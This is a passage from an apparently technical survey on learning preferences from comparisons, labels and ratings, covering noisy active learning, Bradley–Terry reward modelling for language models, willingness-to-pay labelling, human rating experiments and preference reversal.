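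ADGAC mislabels at most a share ε of patients, with probability 1 − δ, if the share of random pairs compared wrongly is at most of order ε²δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about one pair in 2,000, ignoring constants. ADGAC can tolerate a much larger share of wrong labels, up to order ε.

The square is unavoidable if the learner uses labels only to place a threshold on the nurse's ranking. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients are urgent, and the nurse's ranking swaps the 100 least urgent of them with the 100 most urgent of the patients who can wait. She then gets 10,000 pairs wrong, or 2% of the total, but any threshold mislabels at least 100 patients, or 10%. Xu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the share of patients mislabelled is the square root of the share of wrong comparisons.

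When labels are noisy near the threshold, a learner without comparisons needs a number of labels proportional to d(1/ε)^(2κ−2), where d is the number of measurements. With comparisons, the total number of labels and comparisons is proportional to d + (1/ε)^(2κ−2). For d = 50, ε = 0.1 and κ = 2, comparisons reduce the total from 5,000 to 150, ignoring constants and logarithms.

But the comparisons may now be wrong on only a fraction of pairs of order ε^(2κ)δ, or one in 200,000 with δ = 0.05. The result therefore allows noisy labels but requires almost perfect comparisons. A nurse who finds it hard to label patients near the threshold would probably also make mistakes comparing two patients on either side of it.

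### Cycles of preference

Noisy answers can also contradict each other. The nurse might say that A is more urgent than B, B more urgent than C, and C more urgent than A. No set of scores fits all three answers, so methods that require scores consistent with every answer fail. These include minimax regret and Kane and colleagues' inferences.

Xu and colleagues describe two other simple methods that fail. The first uses "more urgent than this reference patient" as a classification rule, with one rule for each possible reference patient. If the answers need not follow any order, these rules can label patients in every possible way (the VC dimension is infinite), so a good fit to past patients doesn't guarantee a good fit to new ones. The second uses each comparison as a label for the difference between two patients' measurements, which fails without further assumptions about the noise.

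ADGAC avoids the problem by sorting with Quicksort. It picks a patient, uses a single answer to place each of the others above or below that patient, and repeats this within the two groups. It never checks whether the answers are consistent, so it always produces a ranking. The nurse may also answer differently depending on which patient comes first in the question, so ADGAC randomizes the order within each pair.

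The nurse can have stable utilities and still give answers that form a cycle. If three options have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, her three answers form a cycle about 21% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues describe a rule that distinguishes cycles caused by such random error from others. Under the model, the two directions round a cycle are equally likely, here about 10.4% each. If she goes round one way much more often than the other, Bradley–Terry error cannot explain her cycles.

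### When repeating a question doesn't help

Rob-Comptron repeats a question 116 times, which is useless if the nurse gives the same answer every time. The learner has to compare the nurse's answers to different questions instead.

Hopkins and colleagues adapt a sorting method by Braverman and Mossel, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. If patient A is more urgent than patient B, the answers should place most patients between them below A and above B, so a wrong answer about A and B conflicts with many others. With high probability, the method places every patient within about c log n positions of their true rank, where c depends on the error rate. The learner can therefore trust the order of patients who are far apart in the ranking, and it bases its inferences on those pairs.

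The resulting classifier leaves a small share of patients unlabeled and, with high probability, labels all the rest correctly. However, the bound on the number of questions is proportional to 1/λ¹⁰, where 1/2 + λ is the smallest probability of a correct answer. If the highest error rate rises from 30% to 40%, λ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the bound grows by a factor of 1,024. If errors were independent, the number of repetitions needed would only quadruple. The bound may well be loose, but persistent errors are clearly harder to deal with than independent ones.

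The method needs many patients, so that comparisons with some can confirm the positions of others. It cannot correct a belief that affects all the relevant comparisons, such as the nurse's mistake about the rash. Asking other nurses could correct it, as long as they don't share the belief and would otherwise make the same decisions.

### Larger questions and worse answers

A larger k gives finer information but may make the answers worse, by an amount that depends on where the errors come from. Suppose two patients' gaps differ by 0.1, so that a question about one of each has a repetition factor of 400. If the learner asks about ten of each instead, the totals differ by 1.

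| How the nurse's error arises | Growth of the error with ten copies | Factor with ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| She makes one error about the whole total | none | 4.7 |
| She makes a separate error about each patient | √10 times | about 40 |
| She misjudges each type of patient once, then multiplies | 10 times | 400 |

In the first row, one large question is much better than many small ones. In the second, it replaces about ten small questions, but the nurse has to consider ten times as many patients. In the third, using copies doesn't help. If she loses track of large groups, her error could grow even faster, and the larger question would be worse than the smaller one. Asking her both versions several times would give some idea of which row is closest, if she doesn't just remember her answers.

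The next table shows what this could mean for Comptron with 100 patients. The error rates, chosen for illustration, are 10% for questions about up to 15 patients, 30% for up to 63, and 45% for up to 255. The learner asks the smallest possible question in each round.

| k | Guaranteed error, as a share of the largest gap | Questions without noise | Answers with noise, before the factor for confidence |
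|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/8 | 496 | 775 |
| 64 | 1/32 | 694 | about 2,000 |
| 256 | 1/128 | 892 | about 21,800 |

Making the estimates four times as precise costs 2.6 times as many answers the first time, but almost 11 times as many the second.

The extra precision may not help much anyway. If the best rule is wrong for a third of the sampled patients and the largest gap is 1, k = 16 adds at most about 0.04 to the regret, and k = 64 adds at most about 0.01. But with only 100 patients, the average utility of a single rule can easily be off by 0.05 by chance, so the clinic would probably gain more from collecting more patient records than from asking the nurse about larger groups.

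## Whether choices reveal strength of preference

So far, errors have mostly been a problem, but they might also carry information. If the nurse sometimes changes her mind about sprained ankles but never about chest tightness, perhaps the decision matters more for the chest patients. A learner that could infer the size of a utility gap from such patterns would have less need for k-comparisons or gambles. Researchers who train language models disagree about whether this works, and their data consist mostly of within-case comparisons. For them, a case is a prompt, a decision is a response to it, and a decision rule is a language model.

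### The argument against ordinal data

Whitfill and Slocum argue that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can reliably find the language model its developer would most prefer. Their argument has four steps.

1. No available model gives the best response to every prompt, so improving some responses makes others worse.
2. When each of two models is better on some prompts, the choice between them depends on how much each improvement matters.
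3. The data show only which of two responses to the same prompt is better.
4. Two developers can agree on every such comparison and still prefer different models, because they give the prompts different weights.

As we saw earlier, any method that uses only these data must fail one of the two developers. In the paper's example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is better overall by 99.6.

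The first step is an empirical claim, and the training run mentioned earlier, in which 27% of examples got worse, is some evidence for it. The second and fourth steps are hard to dispute if utilities add up across prompts. But the theorem shows only that no method works for every possible preference and every set of available models, not how often ordinal data lead to the wrong model in practice.

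The main objection is to the third step. It says that the data contain more than an order.

### What choice frequencies add

The proof assumes that each comparison has one fixed answer, but in a random utility model the answers vary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the utility difference equals the log-odds of choosing the better option, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose people choose the better response 73% of the time for one prompt and 88% of the time for another. The log-odds are about 1 and 2, so the utility difference is twice as large for the second prompt.

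In the clinic, the nurse would choose correctly 71% of the time for chest tightness and 57% for ankles. The log-odds of a correct choice are 0.9 and 0.3, which equal the true utility gaps. The learner could then choose between thresholds of 3 and 8 using only within-case comparisons. It could not do this if the nurse never made a mistake.

Whitfill and Slocum reply that most datasets compare each pair of responses only once, so we cannot observe how often one is chosen over the other. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, offer a solution. They contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. Its 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models, so each model took part in about 26,000. A reward model has far less data about any one response, but it predicts utility from features of the text,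 so comparisons of similar responses can substitute for repeated ones. Sun and colleagues prove that if the utility function is smooth and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a suitable neural network's estimates of utility differences converge on the true differences as the number of comparisons grows.

Choice frequencies reveal strength of preference best when the responses are close in utility. The error bound is divided by approximately p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one response over the other. This factor is 0.25 for an even split but 0.01 when p is 99%. Whitfill and Slocum's main example involves larger differences. Nearly everyone will choose a response without an obvious spelling error over the same response with one, and accurate health information over dangerous advice. Under Bradley–Terry, utility differences of 5 and 10 give frequencies of 99.3% and 99.995%,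 which would be hard to distinguish in most datasets.

The learner could avoid this problem by including responses of intermediate quality. A difference of 10 is the sum of ten differences of 1, and for each of those people would choose the better response 73% of the time. The spelling example therefore doesn't defeat the objection on its own.

### When the noise is not the same everywhere

A more serious problem is that choice frequencies depend on both the utility difference and the amount of noise. If the errors are half as large for the second prompt, a difference of 1 produces a frequency of 88%, and the two improvements matter equally. Likewise, chest tightness is probably harder to judge than a sprained ankle. If the nurse's errors are three times as large for chest patients, she will be right 57% of the time for both types of patient. A learner that assumes equal noise will then estimate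 equal gaps.

Frequencies may also reflect disagreement between people. In Sun and colleagues' model, each annotator always gives the same answer to a given question, but annotators have different biases, so the frequency is the share of annotators who prefer a response. Suppose that for one prompt, everyone prefers the new response to the old one by 0.1. For another prompt, 60% of people prefer the new response by 1 and the other 40% prefer the old one by 0.1. The average gain from the new response is 0.1 for the first prompt and 0.56 for the second, although fewer people prefer the new response for the second. Sun and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that differences in bias have the same distribution for every pair of responses.

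Some methods define the noise so that the log-odds of a choice equal the utility difference. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, have a language model score solutions to mathematical problems from 0 to 1 and make this assumption about the scores. They prove that training then recovers the scores, up to a constant for each problem. But scores can differ by at most 1, so this assumption implies that a grader would choose a perfect solution over a worthless one only 73% of the time. Real graders would presumably choose the perfect one much more often, so these log-odds are a poor guide to how a person would choose.

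Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, let the noise vary. Each response has a mean utility r and a spread s, which is the standard deviation of its utility across people or occasions. The probability that someone prefers the first of two responses is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot determine both r and s. If we add a constant to every mean, or multiply all the means and spreads by the same positive number, every probability stays the same.

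These two changes would not affect which language model is best. But if every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the same algebra allows a different multiplier for each prompt. A medical improvement of 3 with a spread of 3 gives the same frequency, 76%, as a spelling improvement of 1 with a spread of 1. So, as Whitfill and Slocum claimed, the data don't determine how much the medical prompt matters relative to the spelling prompt.

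### Anchor questions

Fang and colleagues solve this with two yes-or-no questions about individual responses. Each asks whether a response's utility is above a fixed threshold, or *anchor*, for instance "Is this at least acceptable?" and "Is this good?" If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of people who say yes, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))  and  r = τ₁ + s · Φ⁻¹(q₁)

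Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1. If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1, but the spread is 2.

The thresholds must mean the same thing for every prompt. If people have a stricter standard for "good" medical advice than for "good" spelling, each prompt again has its own scale.

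Fang and colleagues took their anchor labels from an existing reward model and from language models acting as judges, so they did not test whether people can keep to a common standard. They trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of responses, and tested how often the models ranked the better response first. With labels from one of the language-model judges, the anchored model's accuracy on the RewardBench test was 80.4%, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry and 73.2% for a model with variable noise but no anchors. On a second test, the anchored model scored 58.2% and Bradley–Terry 59.3%.

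The anchor labels also added the judge's opinion of each response, so better identification may explain only part of the improvement on RewardBench. Giving the same labels to a Bradley–Terry model would help separate the two effects.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Another approach is to ask which of two responses to different prompts is better. Sun and colleagues recommend these *cross-prompt comparisons* because they tend to be easier. Responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality than two responses by the same model to the same prompt, which are often about equally good. In one of their examples, annotators judge 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality varies within them, their formula gives 72.5% for cross-prompt pairs.

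In their experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons were better at picking the best of 500 responses to a prompt. The advantage was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality and mostly disappeared when their quality varied a lot. However, the annotators were reward models whose scores were already on a common scale, so the experiments don't show whether people can compare responses to different prompts.

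Sun and colleagues only try to recover the order of the utilities. This is enough to pick the best response to a prompt, but not to choose between models that do well on different prompts. Without noise, cross-prompt comparisons reveal only which response has higher utility, and this does not determine which difference in utility is larger.

Choices can reveal more about strength of preference when they are noisy. Suppose the good and bad medical responses have utilities of 3 and 0 with a spread of 3, and the good and bad spelling responses have utilities of 1 and 0 with a spread of 1.

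| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Φ⁻¹ of the share |
|---|---|---|
| Good medical, bad medical | 76% | 0.71 |
| Good spelling, bad spelling | 76% | 0.71 |
| Good medical, good spelling | 74% | 0.63 |
| Bad medical, good spelling | 38% | −0.32 |
| Good medical, bad spelling | 83% | 0.95 |

The first two rows are identical, so they can't show which gap is larger. In the last three rows, the noise is the same because each comparison involves one medical and one spelling response. Replacing the bad medical response with the good one raises the last column by 0.95, from −0.32 to 0.63. Replacing the good spelling response with the bad one raises it by 0.32, from 0.63 to 0.95. The medical gap is therefore three times as large. This calculation assumes that the spread depends only on the prompt and that people judge all responses on a single scale.

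The second assumption may well be false. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that cross-prompt comparisons make sense if a single reward function underlies all the answers. This is plausible for two prompts that differ by one word, but less so if the reward function changes abruptly from one prompt to another. People might also judge each response by how well it answers its own prompt. A perfect spelling correction would then score as highly as perfect medical advice, and the learner would underestimate the importance of the medical prompt.

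A developer may also have no answer to such questions, because choosing between language models doesn't require a view on whether a good medical answer is better than a good spelling correction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models trained on same-prompt comparisons, whose scores are not absolute utilities. A more relevant question is which of two *improvements* matters more, which is a 2-comparison.

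### Response times and agreement

Asking people to compare improvements takes extra work, so in *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) try to infer the answers from data that annotators already produce. People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. But some people are faster than others, and long texts take longer to read, so *ResponseRank* compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator.

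For example, suppose an annotator takes 1.2 seconds to choose between one pair of responses and 2.3 seconds to choose between another. The method ranks the first preference as stronger and fits utilities that favor the chosen response in both pairs, by a larger margin in the first. It uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't depend on how many seconds correspond to a given difference in utility. In effect, it treats the annotator as having answered a 2-comparison. If a group contains only one comparison, the method is the same as Bradley–Terry.

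In simulations where faster answers indicated larger utility differences, *ResponseRank* needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to perform equally well. On MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowdworkers, its results depended on which sign of preference strength it used.

| Sign of a strong preference | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among four annotators | 3.0 percentage points better |
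| The annotator's own description, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Response time | Poor |

Response times may have failed because they included the time annotators spent giving reasons and rating several qualities. Agreement worked much better, allowing the method to match Bradley–Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement is a choice frequency, and as described above, people may all agree about something that hardly matters. The benchmark also tests only whether a reward model can identify the best response to a prompt, so the results don't show that the method weights different prompts correctly.

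Questions about "slight" and "clear" preferences may still be useful if people apply the words consistently. Ge and colleagues, in work on voters, treat such an answer as showing whether a utility difference exceeds a fixed threshold. The learner then observes what share of voters have a strong preference. As with anchors, this requires the threshold to be the same for every question. If people use "clear" to mean "clear for a spelling question", the learner can infer little from the answer about how much the question matters.

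### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers directly for the size of each improvement. The labellers chose the better of two responses and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If utility is measured in dollars, an improvement worth $5 matters as much as five improvements worth $1. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough accurate answers of this kind, a learner can always find the best available model.

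Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgements and were paid about $15 an hour. They did not have to pay the amounts they stated. According to the labellers, giving an amount took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing a response. One of the higher amounts, 6.34, was for replacing an error message with a full answer to a question about data structures. One of the lower amounts, 0.13, was for a more formal explanation of "nuclear family".

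On a small set of shared questions, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum also found that the distribution of amounts was more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution. They took this as evidence against Bradley–Terry, but it is weak evidence, because Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the errors on each pair, not for the utility differences across pairs.

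They then compared two ways of training on the data. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts a language model using only the choices, while their variant, CDPO, uses the amounts.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the model that the labeller prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Ranks the better of two responses first | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
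| The same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row is the most direct test of the theory. The two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge the individual responses and then say which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO picked different models in 48 of 401 trials. The published percentages imply that only CDPO was right in 32 of these, only DPO was right in 4, and the labeller was indifferent in the other 12. Ordinal data therefore led to a worse choice than willingness-to-pay amounts did in about 8% of trials. This figure probably overstates the advantage of willingness to pay, since Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one for its promising results.

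The other rows fit the idea that CDPO concentrates on important improvements and gives up some style. But both methods were barely better than chance at ranking responses, and these rows have no error bars. The results also changed a lot with a setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. At one value, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. At another, both ranked 34% correctly.

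In a separate simulation, CDPO achieved 50% more utility than DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. However, CDPO received the exact utility differences, while DPO received only error-free choices, which contain no information about strength of preference. Adding Bradley–Terry noise to the choices would have better tested the objection that choice frequencies reveal strength.

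### Whether a dollar means the same to everyone

Willingness to pay measures utility only if an extra dollar is always worth the same amount of utility. Economists call such preferences *quasi-linear*, and Whitfill and Slocum assume them throughout. The assumption is reasonable for small amounts but not for large ones, because people can't pay more than they have.

For example, suppose someone has $1,000 and their utility from money is its natural logarithm. They would pay up to $9.95 for an improvement that raises their utility by 0.01, and up to $993 for one that raises it by 5. The second improvement raises their utility 500 times as much, but they would pay only about 100 times as much for it. This matters little when the choice is between two chatbot answers worth a few cents, but it would matter in the clinic, where the largest differences in utility could involve someone's life.

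Differences in wealth cause a further problem when the learner combines several people's answers. If a dollar is worth five times as much to a student as to a surgeon, the student might pay $2 for an improvement and the surgeon $10, even though it matters equally to both. Adding up the amounts would give the surgeon's opinions five times the weight of the student's.

Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing. But the theorem is about one person's preferences, and the data come from five people. The division removes the effect of wealth, but also any real difference in how much people care.

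The correction can also hide differences between prompts. In the training data, each judgement came from only one labeller. Suppose one labeller had mostly medical questions and valued improvements at $10 to $30, while another had mostly questions of style and valued improvements at 10 to 30 cents. The correction would make both sets of improvements look equally important. Assigning prompts to labellers at random would largely prevent this.

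*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) notes that economists often justify comparing utility between people by assuming preferences have a quasi-linear or expected-utility form. The common unit then comes from that assumption, and collecting more amounts from the same people doesn't test it.

Labellers may also find it hard to put themselves in the user's place. They were asked what they themselves would pay, but someone else may have written the prompt, and a labeller has little to lose from bad advice about another person's illness.

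Other ways of measuring strength avoid some of these problems. Whitfill and Slocum also had labellers value improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1, which does not involve money. They suggest trying choices between lotteries, which could work like the earlier gambles about which patient will arrive, with prompts in place of patients. Such choices would not require any assumption about wealth or the pattern of errors. They would be enough for a single developer who maximises expected utility, but combining several people's answers would still require deciding how much weight to give each person.

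## How people answer comparisons, labels and ratings

Whitfill and Slocum's labellers reported taking only slightly longer to state an amount than to choose a response. This fits poorly with the usual argument for comparisons, that people find them much easier than other questions. The argument combines four claims: comparisons are faster to answer, people answer them more consistently when asked again, the answers are more often correct, and each answer is more useful to the learner.

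Theoretical papers mostly assume that people answer comparisons more easily or accurately than other queries. Yona and colleagues write that comparing two labels is often much easier than finding the best of many, and Hopkins and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues for the claim that comparisons are sometimes more accurate than labels. Neither paper tests its claim on people.

### Speed and consistency

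Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave people the same questions in two forms. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. One version of each task asked for numbers, such as the age of each person in ten photographs, and the other showed the items in pairs and asked which was older, larger or better. Each worker got one version at random.

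The workers who compared finished much sooner. The median time for 25 circles was 98 seconds to compare their sizes and 181 seconds to estimate them, and in the other six tasks comparing took between 44% and 73% as long as rating. But the workers who compared also gave fewer answers. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) lists the number of responses for six of the tasks, and the totals imply one comparison for every two items. Dividing the times in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later paper with corrected figures, by the number of answers gives the following times per answer.

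| Task | Items | Whole task, comparing / rating | Per comparison | Per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages in photographs | 10 | 31 s / 70 s | 6.2 s | 7.0 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 66 s / 134 s | 13.2 s | 13.4 s |
| Distances between cities | 16 | 84 s / 144 s | 10.5 s | 9.0 s |
| Relevance of search results | 20 | 105 s / 185 s | 10.5 s | 9.3 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 8 | 316 s / 525 s | 79 s | 66 s |
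| Quality of advertising taglines | 10 | 251 s / 342 s | 50 s | 34 s |

A comparison therefore took about as long as a rating, and for taglines it took about 50% longer. Time spent reading the instructions makes the shorter version look a little slower than it was. Even so, comparisons are quick only in that people look at two items in the time they would need to rate one. That does little to meet the earlier break-even requirement that a comparison take at most half as long as a label. A yes-or-no label is probably quicker to give than a numerical rating.

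Each worker did a task only once, so these experiments cannot show whether people would give the same answer if asked again. They measure only how much different workers disagree, which also reflects differences in taste.

### Accuracy

To compare the two forms, Shah and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items received the higher number. A tie counted as half an error. The tagline and search-result tasks have no correct answers, so the table shows how often workers disagreed with each other on them.

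| Task | Comparisons | Converted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of circles | 6% wrong | 17% wrong |
| Ages | 13% wrong | 17% wrong |
| Distances | 17% wrong | 20% wrong |
| Piano notes | 20% wrong | 29% wrong |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% wrong | 42% wrong |
| Search results | 31% disagreement | 35% disagreement |
| Taglines | 44% disagreement | 42% disagreement |

When people compare two circles or two piano notes, they must be doing something other than rating each and subtracting. If they were rating and subtracting, the two columns would be about the same, but they clearly differ. Ratings may therefore be less informative than comparisons in these tasks, even though anyone who has the ratings can work out the order.

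The evidence for the other tasks is weaker. If we treat the answers as independent, the differences for ages, distances and spelling are all within about 1.3 standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. The advantage of comparisons also looked larger in the 2014 paper, which reported a 46% error rate for distance ratings and had comparisons slightly ahead for taglines. The 2015 paper lowered that error rate to 20% and has comparisons slightly behind for taglines.

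*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* examines whether the two forms of question produce different answers, regardless of which is more accurate. For each pair of items, its test measures how much the share of people who favour one item differs between the forms. It then shuffles the answers between the forms many times to see how often chance alone produces differences as large. The p-value for all six tasks combined was 0.003. Among the individual tasks, only judging age from photographs gave a clear result (0.001), while the other p-values ranged from 0.08 for taglines to 0.75 for distances. The paper suggests that the form of the question matters more for subjective tasks. This is possible, but age, which showed the clearest difference, is a matter of fact.

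Comparing two photographs or two circles is an item comparison. Comparing two taglines for the same product, or two results for the same search, is closer to a within-case comparison, because both are possible answers to one problem. Comparisons slightly reduced disagreement about search results but not about taglines. Disagreement about taglines was 44%, not much less than the 50% expected if people answered at random. None of the seven tasks tested labels.

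### When a comparison is worth more than a rating

Because a comparison has only two possible answers and a rating can have a hundred, Shah and colleagues ask how much more accurate comparisons must be to make up for the difference. In their model, each of d items has a true quality between −B and B. A rating is the true quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σc. A comparison reports which of two items is better after an error with standard deviation σ is added to the difference between their true qualities.

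Suppose the learner has n answers, spread evenly over the items or over all pairs. With ratings, the average squared error per item is

dσc² / n

With comparisons, the smallest error that a learner can guarantee lies between

0.0008κ · dσ² / n  and  (5/κ²) · dσ² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ)) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both forms depend on n and d in the same way, so collecting more answers or adding more items does not change which is better. Only the sizes of the errors and the range of qualities matter. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend trying both forms on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

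The bounds are too loose to settle many real choices between comparisons and ratings. Since κ is never more than 1/4, the factor 5/κ² is at least 80. Comparing is guaranteed to be better only if the errors in ratings are at least about nine times as large as those in comparisons. With B = σ = 1, the errors in ratings would have to be about 100 times as large.

For items close in quality, a standard large-sample calculation shows that a comparison carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the noisy difference itself. But each comparison gives information about two items instead of the one covered by a rating. The resulting error is about (π/4) · dσ²/n, so comparisons are better than ratings if σ is less than about 1.13σc. When items are far apart in quality, everyone gives the same answer, so comparisons provide less information about the size of the difference.

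The published version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, concludes that σ is less than √2σc, since subtracting one rating from another combines two errors, but this still allows σ to be larger than σc. If every pair in a task were equally far apart, the error rates on Mechanical Turk would imply that σ is about 0.9σc for circles and piano notes, 1.1σc for spelling, and 1.2σc for ages and distances. These rough estimates suggest that comparisons are sometimes worth more than ratings and sometimes less.

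Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from the answers of five randomly chosen workers and repeated this 100 times. The rank correlation in the next table is the share of pairs in the right order in these estimates minus the share in the wrong order.

| Task | Squared error, comparing / rating | Rank correlation, comparing / rating |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 / 0.350 | 0.277 / 0.129 |
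| Distances | 0.168 / 0.330 | 0.547 / 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 / 0.508 | 0.513 / 0.304 |

This is the best evidence here that comparisons are more useful per answer, because the workers who compared gave half as many answers and still did about as well or better. However, the distance result looks suspicious. Someone who orders 80% of pairs correctly has a rank correlation of 0.6, and pooling five such people should raise it, but the pooled correlation is only 0.085. A few wild guesses could have distorted the averages. But the 2014 paper reports the same pooled figures alongside an error rate of 46%, which fits a correlation of 0.085 much better, so the pooled figures may predate the correction.

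The usefulness of comparisons also depends on which pairs the learner picks. If it compares each item only with the next one in a list, it has to estimate the difference between the first and last by adding up every step between them, and the errors accumulate. The squared error, summed over all items, then grows at least as fast as d³/n. Comparing all pairs, or comparing every item with a single reference item, reduces this to d²/n, ignoring constants. In a separate experiment with 140 workers per task, comparing all pairs generally gave the smallest errors and comparing neighbours the largest.

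### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Developers of reward models face the same choice. The HelpSteer2 dataset contains ratings of responses, and HelpSteer2-Preference contains pairwise preferences between the same responses. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) used both datasets to train reward models from 40 language models. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better.

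Ahrabian and colleagues designed their experiment to compare the language models, and it does not cleanly compare the two kinds of data. A model trained on ratings produces several scores for each response, for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. To combine them into one score, they chose the weights that best predicted a held-out set of pairwise preferences, so the combined score depended partly on comparisons. They also trained for two passes through the ratings but only one through the preferences.

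Ties also make it harder to compare training on ratings with training on preferences fairly. Two equal ratings indicate that two responses are about equally good, but the usual way of training on preferences requires a winner and a loser for every pair. If the preference data omit pairs that people could not tell apart, a reward model trained on ratings has information that one trained on preferences lacks. A fair test would use the same pairs, including ties, and the same amount of annotators' time for both.

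The choice of language model also had a large effect. Replacing the most popular model with the best one of similar size improved the results by 3% to 14%, so comparing ratings with preferences could easily be misleading if the two used different language models.

### When the question changes the preference

So far we have assumed that people have one set of preferences and that the two kinds of question measure it with different amounts of error. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic challenged this assumption in 1971. They showed people two gambles, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. They asked people to choose between the gambles and to put a price on each. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called *preference reversal*.

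For example, suppose someone prefers a 90% chance of $10 to a 10% chance of $90, but would sell the first for no less than $8 and the second for no less than $12. A learner that uses the choice would infer that the first gamble has the higher utility, while one that uses the prices would infer that the second does. Asking more questions of either kind would only make each learner more confident in its own conclusion.

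Careless answers cannot explain this, because random mistakes would make people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safer gamble about as often, and that happens much less. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or flaws in the experiments caused the effect. In 1979 they tested several such explanations, using real money, and the reversals persisted.

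One of the three remaining explanations is that a question about dollars makes people focus more on the dollar amounts, so they put too high a price on the long shot. Another is that preferences really are intransitive, in which case no utility function fits them. For example, a person may prefer the safer gamble to the long shot, the long shot to $10 for certain, and $10 to the safer gamble.

The third explanation is that reversals result from the way researchers pay people for their answers. Researchers often draw a random price and buy the gamble if that price is at least as high as the one the person stated. People who obey the independence axiom then do best by stating their true price, but other people may not. But reversals also occur when no money changes hands, so the payment method cannot be the whole explanation.

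Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each gamble and a fixed sum, which could be $10 in the example. If the person takes the $10 over the long shot, then $12 was too high a price. If they take the long shot over the $10, but the $10 over the safer gamble, their choices are intransitive. Most of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot, and a small minority came from intransitive choices.

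This gives some support to using comparisons. A learner can find a price through a series of choices between the gamble and fixed sums, as with the bound queries described earlier, instead of asking for it directly. But the evidence doesn't prove that choices reveal what people really want, because overpricing here means stating a price that conflicts with one's choices, and the certainty effect and the wording of outcomes can distort choices too.

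Willingness to pay for better chatbot responses may have the same problem. A labeller might offer $3 for one improvement and $2 for another, then prefer the second if they could have only one. Whitfill and Slocum's theory depends on which improvement is larger, so it would be worth asking labellers directly, for some pairs of prompts, which improvement they would choose.

### Training people to answer as the learner assumes

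If people's answers depend on the question, the learner can try to change how they answer instead of changing its model of them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using tasks in which an agent makes a series of moves and people compare two short stretches of its behaviour.

In one task, a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose two stretches of three moves both start five moves from the goal. In the first, the vehicle collects two coins but ends up eight moves away. In the second, it collects no coins but ends up two moves away.

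| | Points so far | Best total it can still reach | Loss compared with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects coins | −1 | 41 | 4 |
| Drives towards the goal | −3 | 45 | 0 |

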